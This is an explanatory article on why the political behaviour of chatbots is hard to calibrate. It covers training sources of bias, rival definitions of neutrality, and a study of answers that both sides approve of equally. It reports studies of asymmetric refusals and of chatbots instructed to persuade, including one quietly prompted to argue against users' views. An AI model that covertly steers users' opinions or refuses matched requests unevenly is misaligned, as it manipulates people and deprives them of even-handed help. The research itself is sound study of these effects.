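# Why the political behaviour of AI models is hard to calibrate

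## What political behaviour in a language model is, and how developers set it

A language model is a computer system that produces text, using patterns it picked up from the very large body of text on which its developer trained it. Such models run the chatbots ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). People put questions to them about taxes, abortion and candidates as well as about recipes and software, and the replies can favour one political side whether or not the developer intended it. To calibrate this behaviour is to set it to a chosen standard, for instance that the model should favour neither party. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy, which is a separate subject.)

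### What counts as political behaviour

The simplest example of political behaviour is a stated opinion. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes an April 2023 test in which researchers gave ChatGPT pairs of opposing claims and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support". ChatGPT supported the claim that single-payer healthcare would benefit society and rejected the opposite claim. It did the same for a right to abortion, a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on large incomes.

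Few people question a chatbot that way, and an ordinary answer often contains no verdict. Any slant then lies in what the answer emphasises and leaves out. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent political questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 US midterms. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. They still found partisan differences between answers. In the preliminary analysis, these seemed to come from emphasis, since sources and tone hardly varied.

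Word choice and refusals can carry a slant too. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 45 topics. The models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies but only 16.9% of the same questions about Trump's. For positive effects, they refused 15.8% of questions about Biden's policies and 21.0% about Trump's. Answers about the benefits of Biden's policies averaged 170 words, against 147 for Trump's, and even the answers to neutral questions scored as warmer for Biden on an automated measure of tone. Differences in tone and length are weak evidence of unfairness on their own, because the two candidates' policies can differ in their actual effects. The refusals are stronger evidence, because a model that describes the negative effects of one candidate's policies but refuses to do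 so for the other's is treating matched requests differently.

A model can avoid a question without refusing to answer it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told only that schools serve students between 5 and 18. A reply that gave the current share would be accurate, but some readers would take it as an endorsement of that figure.

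The last aspect of political behaviour is how well a model argues a position on request. A model may agree to argue either side of a debate but argue one side badly. Potter and colleagues cite work by Taubenfeld and others in which models assigned to argue a conservative position kept drifting back to left-leaning views.

Researchers use "political lean" to mean a measured tendency to favour one side. Each measurement is specific to the test used, and a model can show a lean in one of the behaviours above but not in another.

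### Where the politics comes from

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can affect its political behaviour. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. For GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI weighted this collection at about 60% material crawled from the internet, 22% curated web content, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia, according to the company's 2020 paper, as quoted by Brookings. The choice of sources and weights determined how often different views appeared in training, although nobody chose the politics of the text sentence by sentence.

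A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and its political leanings can be erratic. Potter and colleagues had three base models vote 100 times each in a simulated contest between Biden and Trump. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden every time, Meta's Llama-3-70B 85 times, and Mistral's Mixtral-8×7B 47 times. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first, so the results partly reflect the order of the names rather than political leanings.

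Developers then give the model further training, called post-training, to shape how it answers people. In the best-known form, human raters compare or score sample answers. The developer uses those judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as the raters would, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If the raters share a political leaning, the reward model can learn it and apply it to questions no rater saw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2023 podcast that the raters' bias was the one that worried him most. The comparison with base models is consistent with that worry but does not prove it. After post-training, Mixtral's votes for Biden rose from 47 to 100 out of 100, and the gap in tone between answers about the two candidates widened across all three models taken together. Potter and colleagues could not tell which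 part of post-training caused these changes, and the raters are one of several possible causes.

Developers can set a model's political behaviour more directly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, chosen dataset. In a 2023 experiment summarised in *Hidden Persuaders*, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on partisan news and social media posts, and the models became partisan. They also became worse than the originals at detecting hate speech and misinformation, so the political slant of the data affected even tasks in which the model isn't asked for an opinion.

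After training, the developer can still write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Fisher and colleagues note that Anthropic has used one to tell its models to avoid subjective political questions, but that such instructions don't handle coded language and implicit bias well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead used a system prompt to make a chatbot argue quietly against its users' opinions, an experiment described below.

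Many chatbots also search the web before answering, and the pages they retrieve have their own political leanings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, a self-described liberal Democrat, who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Her request and the retrieved pages clearly influenced that advice, but an outside observer cannot separate their influence from that of the model's training.

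A developer controls all of these stages but can change some much faster than others. An edit to the system prompt can take effect within hours. Connecting a new source of information takes longer but can be done within an election season. Two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was drawing on registration deadlines and polling places compiled by the group Democracy Works. Fine-tuning usually takes days or weeks, including the checks afterwards. Collecting new human ratings and training a new reward model takes longer still, and a change to the text a model is first trained on generally has to wait for the next model. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these methods a company has used. In mid-April 2023, for example, ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but refused to write one about Trump. When Brookings checked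 again in early May, ChatGPT no longer refused.

Prompting, the quicker adjustment, may also be weaker than post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that post-training raised models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. The ratio might be different for a developer trying to remove a slant.

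### The left lean, from 2023 onward

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By January 2023, Hartmann and colleagues, at universities in Munich and Hamburg, had described its orientation as pro-environmental and left-libertarian. The Brookings tests that spring found similar results, but the model contradicted itself on several topics. For example, it answered "Not support" both to the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the claim that it would be bad policy. Anyone who tried only one wording would have formed a firm but mistaken idea of the model's position.

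Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of Americans in Pew opinion surveys and found a stronger left lean in post-trained models than in earlier base models. Rozado found left leans across 11 political orientation tests. In 2024 Potter and colleagues ran their simulated election on 18 post-trained models, using a prompt designed to get past refusals, and 16 of the models chose Biden in all 100 rounds.

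But a single score can mislead. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scale as US legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on particular topics cancelled out in the average. A developer aiming for a centrist total could reach it by making a model more extreme in the other direction on a few issues.

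In 2026, most models' responses still lean left on US measures by default, that is, when nobody has told the model which side to take or how to balance the answer.

### Who asks, and how far the answers move them

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics vary with the wording of the survey. In mid-October 2026, Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) put the share of US adults using chatbots for election information at 8%, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. Broader questions produce higher estimates. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults surveyed in April said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who did so at least sometimes. Even more people use AI for any purpose. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues,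 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, which can give political answers to people who have never opened a chatbot.

According to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of those users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere. Forty percent asked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. This last group is small, roughly 3% of American adults, but its members asked a model directly for help deciding how to vote.

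Several experiments have tested how such conversations affect voters' views. In the 2024 study by Potter and colleagues, 695 of the 935 registered voters had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversations. Biden's margin in the simulated vote grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About 24% of the initially neutral participants moved towards Biden and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him, while Biden's supporters barely changed. The design does not establish that the models' lean caused the shift, though the two were correlated among neutral voters. Aldahoul and Ibrahim later found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 points on average towards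 that model's measured position.

Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, tested models that were told to persuade voters. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with the largest effect among people who had initially opposed that candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising, by a realistic estimate, shifts vote choices by less than one point. The team also checked the models' claims and found that those made for right-leaning candidates were less accurate across countries and models, even though the models had the same instructions to stick to facts whichever side they argued for.

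Larger effects are possible when a developer optimises for them. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive configuration Hackenburg and colleagues analysed could shift opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, but with a loss of accuracy.

All of these studies arranged for a political conversation to happen, whereas Velez and colleagues tested what happens when nobody arranges one. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom chatbot for everyday purposes, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for an eight-week main test in randomly assigned groups. For one group, the system prompt told the model to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. That happened so rarely that after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the policy mentioned, and the researchers had to add an economics news story and suggested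 conversation topics to raise the share to 60%. The group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views spread in a group), an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. A different group, which had used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, and its opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far.

This is good evidence against the fear that a slanted chatbot gradually converts everyone who uses it for homework and travel plans. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot about candidates shortly before an election, because they raise politics themselves, while the stealth chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. The experiment also pushed each user away from their own view on a single issue, whereas a default lean pushes all users in the same direction on many issues, and small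 shifts in one direction add up in a close race.

### The steps of calibration

A developer who wants to deal with such a lean has to work through several steps, which the 2023 question about single-payer healthcare illustrates. The developer must first choose a target: whether the model should decline to take a side, set out the main positions, or give an answer that people on both sides approve of about equally. The second step is to separate contested questions from largely factual ones. Whether single-payer healthcare is desirable is contested, while what a particular system costs is largely a matter of evidence, and users often ask both together. The developer then measures what the model does now, using enough wordings to catch contradictions like the one Brookings found over basic income, and adjusts the model through ratings, fine-tuning, the system prompt or the search sources. Finally,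 the developer deploys the model to users whose wording, histories and search results vary. A mistake at any step carries over to the next. A model can score perfectly on a test of the wrong target, and a fix that works on the test questions can fail on the questions users ask.

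## Rival definitions of political neutrality

A developer who wants a neutral model first has to decide what neutrality means, because people use the word for several conflicting standards. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether the state should pay families $8,000 a year towards private school fees, a policy known as a school voucher. In the user's state, 60% of adults oppose vouchers and 40% support them. One of the two main parties proposes the full $8,000 and the other proposes no voucher.

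| Standard | What the developer aims for | What the model says about vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | The position halfway between the parties | It recommends a voucher of $4,000. |
| Public opinion | The views of the population, in proportion | It opposes vouchers, or opposes them in six conversations out of ten. |
| Every reasonable view | All the positions that reasonable people hold | It sets out the cases for the full voucher, for no voucher, for a voucher limited to poorer families, and so on. |
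| Procedure | The same treatment whichever side a request comes from | It may say anything, so long as it treats the matching request from the other side in the same way. |
| Aim | No intention to help either side | It may say anything that nobody designed to help a side. |
| Effect | No advantage to either side as a result | It says whatever leaves support at 40%. |

### Where the standards conflict

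Neither party has proposed the midpoint, and few voters may want it. The midpoint also depends on what the parties demand, so a party could move the model's answer its way by asking for more. If the party in favour raised its proposal to $16,000, the midpoint would rise to $8,000, and the model would recommend the party's original proposal.

If 60% of the public opposes vouchers and 40% supports them, a model that matched majority opinion would oppose them, and supporters would have good reason to call that taking a side. The model could also match public opinion by opposing vouchers in six conversations out of ten and supporting them in the other four. Its answers would then mirror the electorate as a whole, but each user would still hear only one side. Researchers often compare models' answers with opinion surveys, as Santurkar and colleagues did, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*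 (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody in this line of research argues that the spread of public opinion is itself neutral.

A model can avoid taking sides by setting out every reasonable view. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues named a similar idea Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as open to respectable debate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have since developed the OvertonScore, which measures the proportion of perspectives inside the window that a model's answer includes, and tested it with 1,208 participants. Stray and colleagues object that adding perspectives can only improve the score, even though longer answers are harder to read and a paragraph that pleases one group may put off another.

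The developer also needs a test of what is reasonable. Rawls (2005) gives one in *Political Liberalism*, though he wrote it for citizens and their doctrines. Reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if the others do. They also accept that people who weigh evidence and values in good faith can end up disagreeing. A reasonable doctrine does not reject the essentials of constitutional democracy. This test excludes a demand for dictatorship but hardly any views about vouchers, even eccentric ones. To keep answers to a readable length, a developer would need a further cut-off, such as how many people hold the view.

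Even-handedness, a procedural standard, suits requests for help. If one user wants a speech in favour of vouchers and another wants one against them, the model should write both equally well. The standard gives much less guidance when a user asks what the state should do. A model that refuses every such question meets it. So does a model that always recommends the cheaper option, because it applies the same rule regardless of who proposed what, even though most of its recommendations would favour the same party.

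The aim standard is probably the easiest to meet and the least useful to the person reading the answer. A model that opposes vouchers only because its training text happened to oppose them would meet it, since nobody intended the result. Much of the left lean that researchers have measured since 2023 may be unintended in the same way.

The effect standard is much stricter, and its meaning is unclear when the sides are unequal in size. Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults in a state are opponents and 40 are supporters, and that an answer persuades one in ten on each side to switch. Six opponents become supporters and four supporters become opponents, which leaves the state at 58 to 42. The answer was equally persuasive to both sides but still shifted the total. To hold the total at 60 to 40, the model would have to convert supporters at one and a half times the rate at which it converted opponents.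 Stray and colleagues object more fundamentally that a model that had to leave everyone's opinion unchanged would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. They think that if one side really has better arguments, those arguments should persuade.

### Procedure, aim and effect in Rawls and Raz

The distinction between procedure, aim and effect comes from a debate about whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Fisher and colleagues extend the same principles to private AI developers. The analogy is fair, although a chatbot cannot pass laws and its users can stop using it.

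Rawls calls a procedure neutral if people can justify it using no moral values, or only thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. He does not claim this for his own theory, because its principles rest on moral ideas about persons and society. He does claim neutrality of aim, which means that the state should do nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (a person's whole outlook on life and morality) over another. He gives up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any lasting institutions cause some ways of life to spread and others to fade. A religion that could survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals would die out under a free constitution. Rawls does not object to this, because he thinks it does the religion's followers no injustice. If the analogy holds, a developer can promise not to aim at helping a party, but not that its model will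 help both parties equally.

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) summarises Rawls as having argued that no one can achieve neutrality of procedure, aim and effect together. That follows trivially if neutrality of effect is impossible on its own, and it does not show that procedure and aim conflict. The paper compares this to fairness in machine learning, where Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no predictor can meet three common fairness measures at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rates. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for neutrality. Dai and Xiao advise developers to keep all the conflicting measures and decide how much inconsistency to accept. That is sensible for an evaluation report, which can list six scores side by side, but a model has to give one answer when a user asks about vouchers.

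The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more sceptical. His 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* has a section headed "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes his definition, under which a person is neutral between two parties only if they could affect how the parties fare, help or hinder both to an equal degree, and do so for reasons that depend on the effect being equal. Raz's neutrality therefore requires both an equal effect and the aim of producing it. When the effect is equal but unintended, he calls it by-product neutrality.

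Raz borrowed an example from Alan Montefiore to separate neutrality from fairness. Two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. The father may be neutral, but he is unfair to the weaker child.

In another example, Uruguay had no trade with either Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have sold both countries a commodity that only one of them was short of. If failing to supply that country counts as hindering it, Uruguay could be neutral only by starting to supply one side in a war, which most people would call a breach of neutrality. Raz concluded that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline from which one measures help and hindrance, and that people can choose different baselines with no rational ground for preferring one. The same problem arises when a chatbot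 refuses to discuss vouchers. If the baseline is a world without chatbots, the refusal changes nothing, but if it is the summary the user could have had, the refusal may hurt whichever side the user knows less about.

Fisher and colleagues cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and infer that developers can come closer to it even if they never reach it. Iwasa reads Raz as denying that anyone can even approximate it. The two readings may be compatible. Once people agree on a baseline, they can measure how far an answer departs from equal help, and a smaller departure is more neutral. Without one, two people can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, and "more neutral" has no settled meaning. A developer that reports progress towards neutrality should state its baseline along with its score.

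### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible in theory and currently impossible to engineer. Some steps of their argument are much stronger than others.

To value neutrality is to value tolerance and civility, which some political outlooks reject. Neutrality therefore can't be justified neutrally. Iwasa quotes Michael Perry, who writes that there is "no neutral justification for neutral political justification". But a referee who is committed to the rules of football can still be neutral between the teams. Similarly, the argument leaves open whether a model can be neutral between supporters and opponents of vouchers, most of whom already accept tolerance and civility.

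According to one argument, the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also a position. Iwasa gives a numerical example in which two citizens want some good in the amounts −4 and 6. The state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, providing that amount favours the third citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three demands. Iwasa puts the chance of finding a neutral value in a real population at almost zero. On a single scale, it is exactly zero once there are three different demands, since no point on a line is equally far from three others. This argument rules out the midpoint as a general standard of neutrality. It does not rule out neutrality for a model that describes the positions without recommending one, although the model's choice of emphasis can still favour a side.

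Fisher and colleagues argue that silence is not neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. They cite Iwasa, but his examples support a weaker conclusion, that inaction can have unequal effects and that "neutral" is vague until someone specifies a baseline. In one example, a father who stays out of a quarrel is unfair but may still be neutral. In another, whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline. Whether a chatbot's refusals help the stronger side is partly an empirical question, and the answer could differ from topic to topic.

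A further problem is that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, even if it was, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and outsiders cannot fully know a decision-maker's intentions. Researchers can reduce these measurement difficulties. For example, Velez and colleagues estimated the average effect of their stealth chatbot on opinion to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A developer's system prompts and training instructions are imperfect evidence of its intentions.

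The technical part of the argument is that neutrality is hard to achieve, not that it is impossible. Training text and human ratings carry biases, and developers can so far reduce them only along particular dimensions. Fisher and colleagues call removing these biases completely an unsolved research challenge. They add that a language model's output is partly random, so a model could be neutral on average and biased on a given occasion. That makes it hard to guarantee that every answer is neutral, but a developer can still measure how often and how far answers stray from neutrality.

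The sound parts of the argument rule out a neutral justification for neutrality and a neutral point on the political spectrum, and they make equal effects under every baseline look unachievable. They do not rule out a model that is impartial between two named sides, on one question, by a stated measure. Fisher and colleagues are less pessimistic than their paper's title suggests, and propose eight ways of approximating neutrality, from refusing to answer to having many models with different leanings.

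The arguments for neutrality are that it leaves decisions to users and acknowledges how hard it is to know which view is best. The arguments against it are that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, and that some may see an attempt at neutrality as censorship. The quality of the available information can also differ between political sides, in which case treating them equally could bring in worse information. According to *Neutrality, Political*, whether neutrality requires neutral reasons or equal impact must depend on the deeper values that people use to justify it. For example, a developer who mainly wants to respect users' judgment has reason to set out every reasonable view, while one who mainly wants both sides to keep trusting the product has reason to find out what both sides think of its answers.

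### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues base their definition on trust. Drawing on research on conflict mediation, they hold that neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides. They would rather have one source of information that everybody trusts than several, each trusted by a different hostile group. They think some widely used AI systems should be neutral, but they don't think every AI system should be.

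Their definition works as follows. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) be the approval that the answer gets from people on one side of the issue, and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) the approval it gets from people on the other. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance between the sides:

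*y*\* = the *y* on the frontier that minimises *f*(*s*₁(*x*, *y*), *s*₂(*x*, *y*))

The function *f* measures imbalance. Its main version is the plain difference, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The alternatives are the ratio of the two scores and a "maximin" version that maximises the lower score. In theory the choice makes no difference. If the frontier is continuous, and some answers on it please one side more while others please the other side more, it must cross the line where *s*₁ = *s*₂. It can cross only once, because when two answers lie on that line, both sides prefer the higher-scoring one. All three versions of *f* are optimised at the crossing, which is the point of maximum equal approval. In practice researchers can test only a handful of answers and must choose the best of those.

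To test the definition, the team chose 20 issues that closely divide Americans, including abortion, gun control, immigration and school vouchers. For each issue, they picked one standard survey question that separates a "for" side from an "against" side. They took ten prompts per issue from Reddit posts and edited them lightly. The prompts ranged from strongly for to strongly against, with two at each of five levels. The models wrote eight answers to each of the 200 prompts, for a total of 1,600. Five of the eight were the default responses of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and one balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

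Each of the 7,434 US participants saw four issues. For each one, they stated their own position, read a randomly chosen answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale. The team released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. Scores run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", so 0.75 corresponds to "agree".

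| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side | Issues (of 20) where it was the maximum equal approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
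| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |

Treating the average scores as scores for eight answers to a single prompt shows how the definition works. Both one-sided answers are on the frontier because the conservative answer scores highest with conservatives (0.74) and the liberal answer scores highest with liberals (0.75), but their gaps are 0.26 and 0.28. The balanced answer is also on the frontier, because only the conservative answer scores higher with conservatives, and it scores 0.21 lower than the balanced answer with liberals. The balanced answer's gap is 0.01.

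Grok's default response also has a gap of 0.01, so a test of balance alone would rate it as neutral as the balanced answer. But it is not on the frontier, because the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with each side. Requiring answers to be on the frontier also rules out an absurd result that Iwasa noticed. If citizens want −4, 1 and 6 of something, the state can treat them almost equally by providing 1,000, which nobody wants but which is about equally far from everyone's preference in proportional terms. A chatbot that refused all political questions might be even-handed in a similar way.

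Grok's small gap is also misleading because it averages over issues on which Grok leaned in opposite directions. Liberals liked its answers more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that opposite leanings also cancelled out in models' overall ideology scores. Grok's default answer reached the frontier on one of the 20 issues, while the balanced answer reached it on 17.

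On average, liberals approved of the other four defaults more than conservatives did, especially GPT's. But conservatives approved of most of the defaults more than liberals did on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Answers to prompts with strong political or emotional language scored lower than answers to neutral prompts on the same issues.

The most encouraging result is that participants' approval of the balanced answer was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued for their own side. Every issue also had at least one type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best answers on vouchers reached 0.70. The paper calls these high rates of approval, which is generous, because 0.60 is nearer to the middle of the scale than to "agree".

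### Limits of the study

On some issues, participants approved less of a balanced answer than of one that took their side. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all, since the balanced answers always gave each side one paragraph. Participants rarely disliked balanced answers strongly (4% of cases, against 14% for one-sided answers), but when they did, they complained more often of false both-sidesism. One wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." On a question of values, a complaint of false both-sidesism is hard to distinguish from disagreement with the other side.

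Summarising the results by conservative and liberal side also simplifies the data. The definition needs only a "for" and an "against" side on each issue, which is useful because many participants mixed liberal and conservative positions. A statistical analysis of their positions found a main liberal-conservative dimension, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to it. A model could therefore have equal approval from liberals and conservatives on the death penalty and yet please one side of that debate much more than the other.

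The study's test also does not fully match its definition, which applies to a single answer to a single prompt. The 29,736 readings were spread over 1,600 answers, so each answer had about 19 readers, or nine or ten per side if the sides were equal, which is too few for a precise score. The study therefore compares types of answer, averaged over the ten prompts on an issue. Only GPT 5.4 wrote balanced answers, so the results do not show how well other models would do with the same format. Participants also rated answers to questions that strangers had asked, and someone who has just typed their own angry question may have less patience with a paragraph for the other side.

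The study covers only value questions, such as whether to tax carbon, and not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. All the participants were Americans recruited through one online platform, Prolific. The method should transfer to a country with several parties and different disputes, but the scores might not.

### Is approval the right thing to equalise?

Approval has practical advantages. Researchers can measure it, and in this study it correlated with trust in the model and willingness to use it again. Stray and colleagues also hypothesise, but did not test, that aiming for approval from both sides would improve the arguments. They expect readers to mark an answer down if it makes their own side's case badly or the other side's case dishonestly, so an answer that satisfies both sides should contain a strong and fair case for each.

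A weakness of maximum equal approval is that it depends on how much disagreement people will tolerate. Suppose a balanced answer about vouchers has an approval score of 0.70 from both sides. Supporters then come to resent any answer that gives opponents a hearing, and their score drops to 0.50. The evidence and arguments haven't changed, but maximum equal approval now requires an answer more favourable to supporters, so the less tolerant side gains. Stray and colleagues discuss the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If this effect were equally strong on both sides, it would do little harm to the balance, but it may not be equally strong on every issue.

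Asking people about fairness would not obviously solve this. On average, participants rated balanced answers up to 2% less fair than answers that argued only for their own side. If people find a one-sided answer fair when they agree with it, their ratings do not measure one-sidedness. The paper itself describes what its statements capture as "ideologically-motivated approval". The method relies on setting the two sides' biases against each other, so neither group has to judge neutrality well by itself.

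Others object that treating unequal sides equally preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues take this criticism from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and reply that the standard gives a minority as much weight as a majority, so the 40% in the invented state would count as much as the 60%. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away from the shared source, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. The first reply works only when the weaker side is also the smaller one, so it doesn't help a large group with little power.

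The standard also counts the disapproval of everyone on a side, whatever their reasons. Rawls would not, because he looks for reasons that citizens with different outlooks can share. He calls doctrines that reject democracy politically unreasonable and says that no more need be said about them in political liberalism. Stray and colleagues think that suppressing a dangerous idea is probably a mistake if enough people hold it to create a recognisable controversy, because factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy itself. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

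Neutrality also depends on who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues assumed two sides per issue, but for future work they suggest that an answer with room for *k* positions should guarantee a place to every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. In the invented state, the 40% who support vouchers could be left out of an answer with room for two positions, because the threshold would be half the population. With room for three, the threshold would fall to a third and they would be guaranteed a place.

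## Telling factual questions from contested ones

Stray and colleagues tested maximum equal approval only on questions of value, and it would work badly on questions of fact. If half the public stopped believing that the climate was warming, the most evenly approved answer would move towards their view, even though the temperature record had not changed. A model therefore has to identify the kind of question before it applies any standard of neutrality. Some questions have an answer that evidence supports, some depend on values, and many political questions combine the two.

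Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, an essay from a company that evaluates AI systems, recommends that a model be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming and present the key claims on all sides when an issue is genuinely contested. Few people would object to that as a general rule, and US federal purchasing rules now call for both "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. People disagree about which questions have overwhelming evidence and which are genuinely contested.

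### A question that mixes both

Suppose a user asks whether the government should tax carbon emissions. This is a question of value because it is about what to do. But most people's answers also depend on their beliefs about the climate and the economy, which evidence can support or weaken.

| Part of the question | Kind | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is human activity warming the climate? | Factual | Settled. It is the main cause of the warming since 1950. |
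| Would a tax reduce emissions? | Factual | Existing carbon taxes have reduced them, by amounts that vary with the price and the country. |
| Would it cost jobs? | Factual | Studies of existing taxes mostly find small effects on total employment. Few places have tried much higher taxes. |
| Who would pay? | Factual, once the design is known | In rich countries, poorer households tend to pay a larger share of their income, unless the government returns the money to them. |
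| How much should people today give up for people in 2100? | Value | Evidence can inform the choice but not settle it. |
| Is it fair to put heavier costs on coal-mining regions? | Value | Evidence can show how large the costs are, but not whether they are fair. |

Some figures look factual but depend partly on a value judgement. One example is the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated it at $120, $190 or $340 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The estimates differed because they used different discount rates, which set how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 2.5% a year, a $100 loss a century from now counts as about $8 today, and at 1.5% it counts as about $23. Interest rates can help in choosing a discount rate, but the choice also reflects how much people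 think they owe to later generations. A model that quoted $190 as "the" cost of a tonne would be taking a position on what is owed to them without telling the user.

A good answer would state plainly that people are warming the climate, report the evidence on how the tax affects emissions and jobs, including the uncertainties, and explain why people with different priorities disagree about it. It would not list doubts about warming among the arguments against the tax, even though some opponents raise them. Someone can accept the climate science and still oppose the tax, for instance because of its effect on coal regions.

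### Rules for drawing the line

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about how to tell factual questions from contested ones, because teachers have to decide which questions to present as open. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) reviews the main proposals. Under Charles Bailey's "behavioural criterion" of 1971, an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. This is easy to apply, since a survey can show whether people disagree, but it makes whether the Holocaust happened an open question because some people deny it. In 2014, some Californian 13- and 14-year-olds were given an assignment on that question. A well-funded campaign could also make a fact controversial under this criterion by persuading enough people to doubt it.

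Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a political criterion. They think schools should prepare students for the debates that matter in public life, even when some of the positions are irrational. Bezalel's *Of Conspiracy and Controversy* tests both criteria on conspiracy theories and concludes that both fail in principle.

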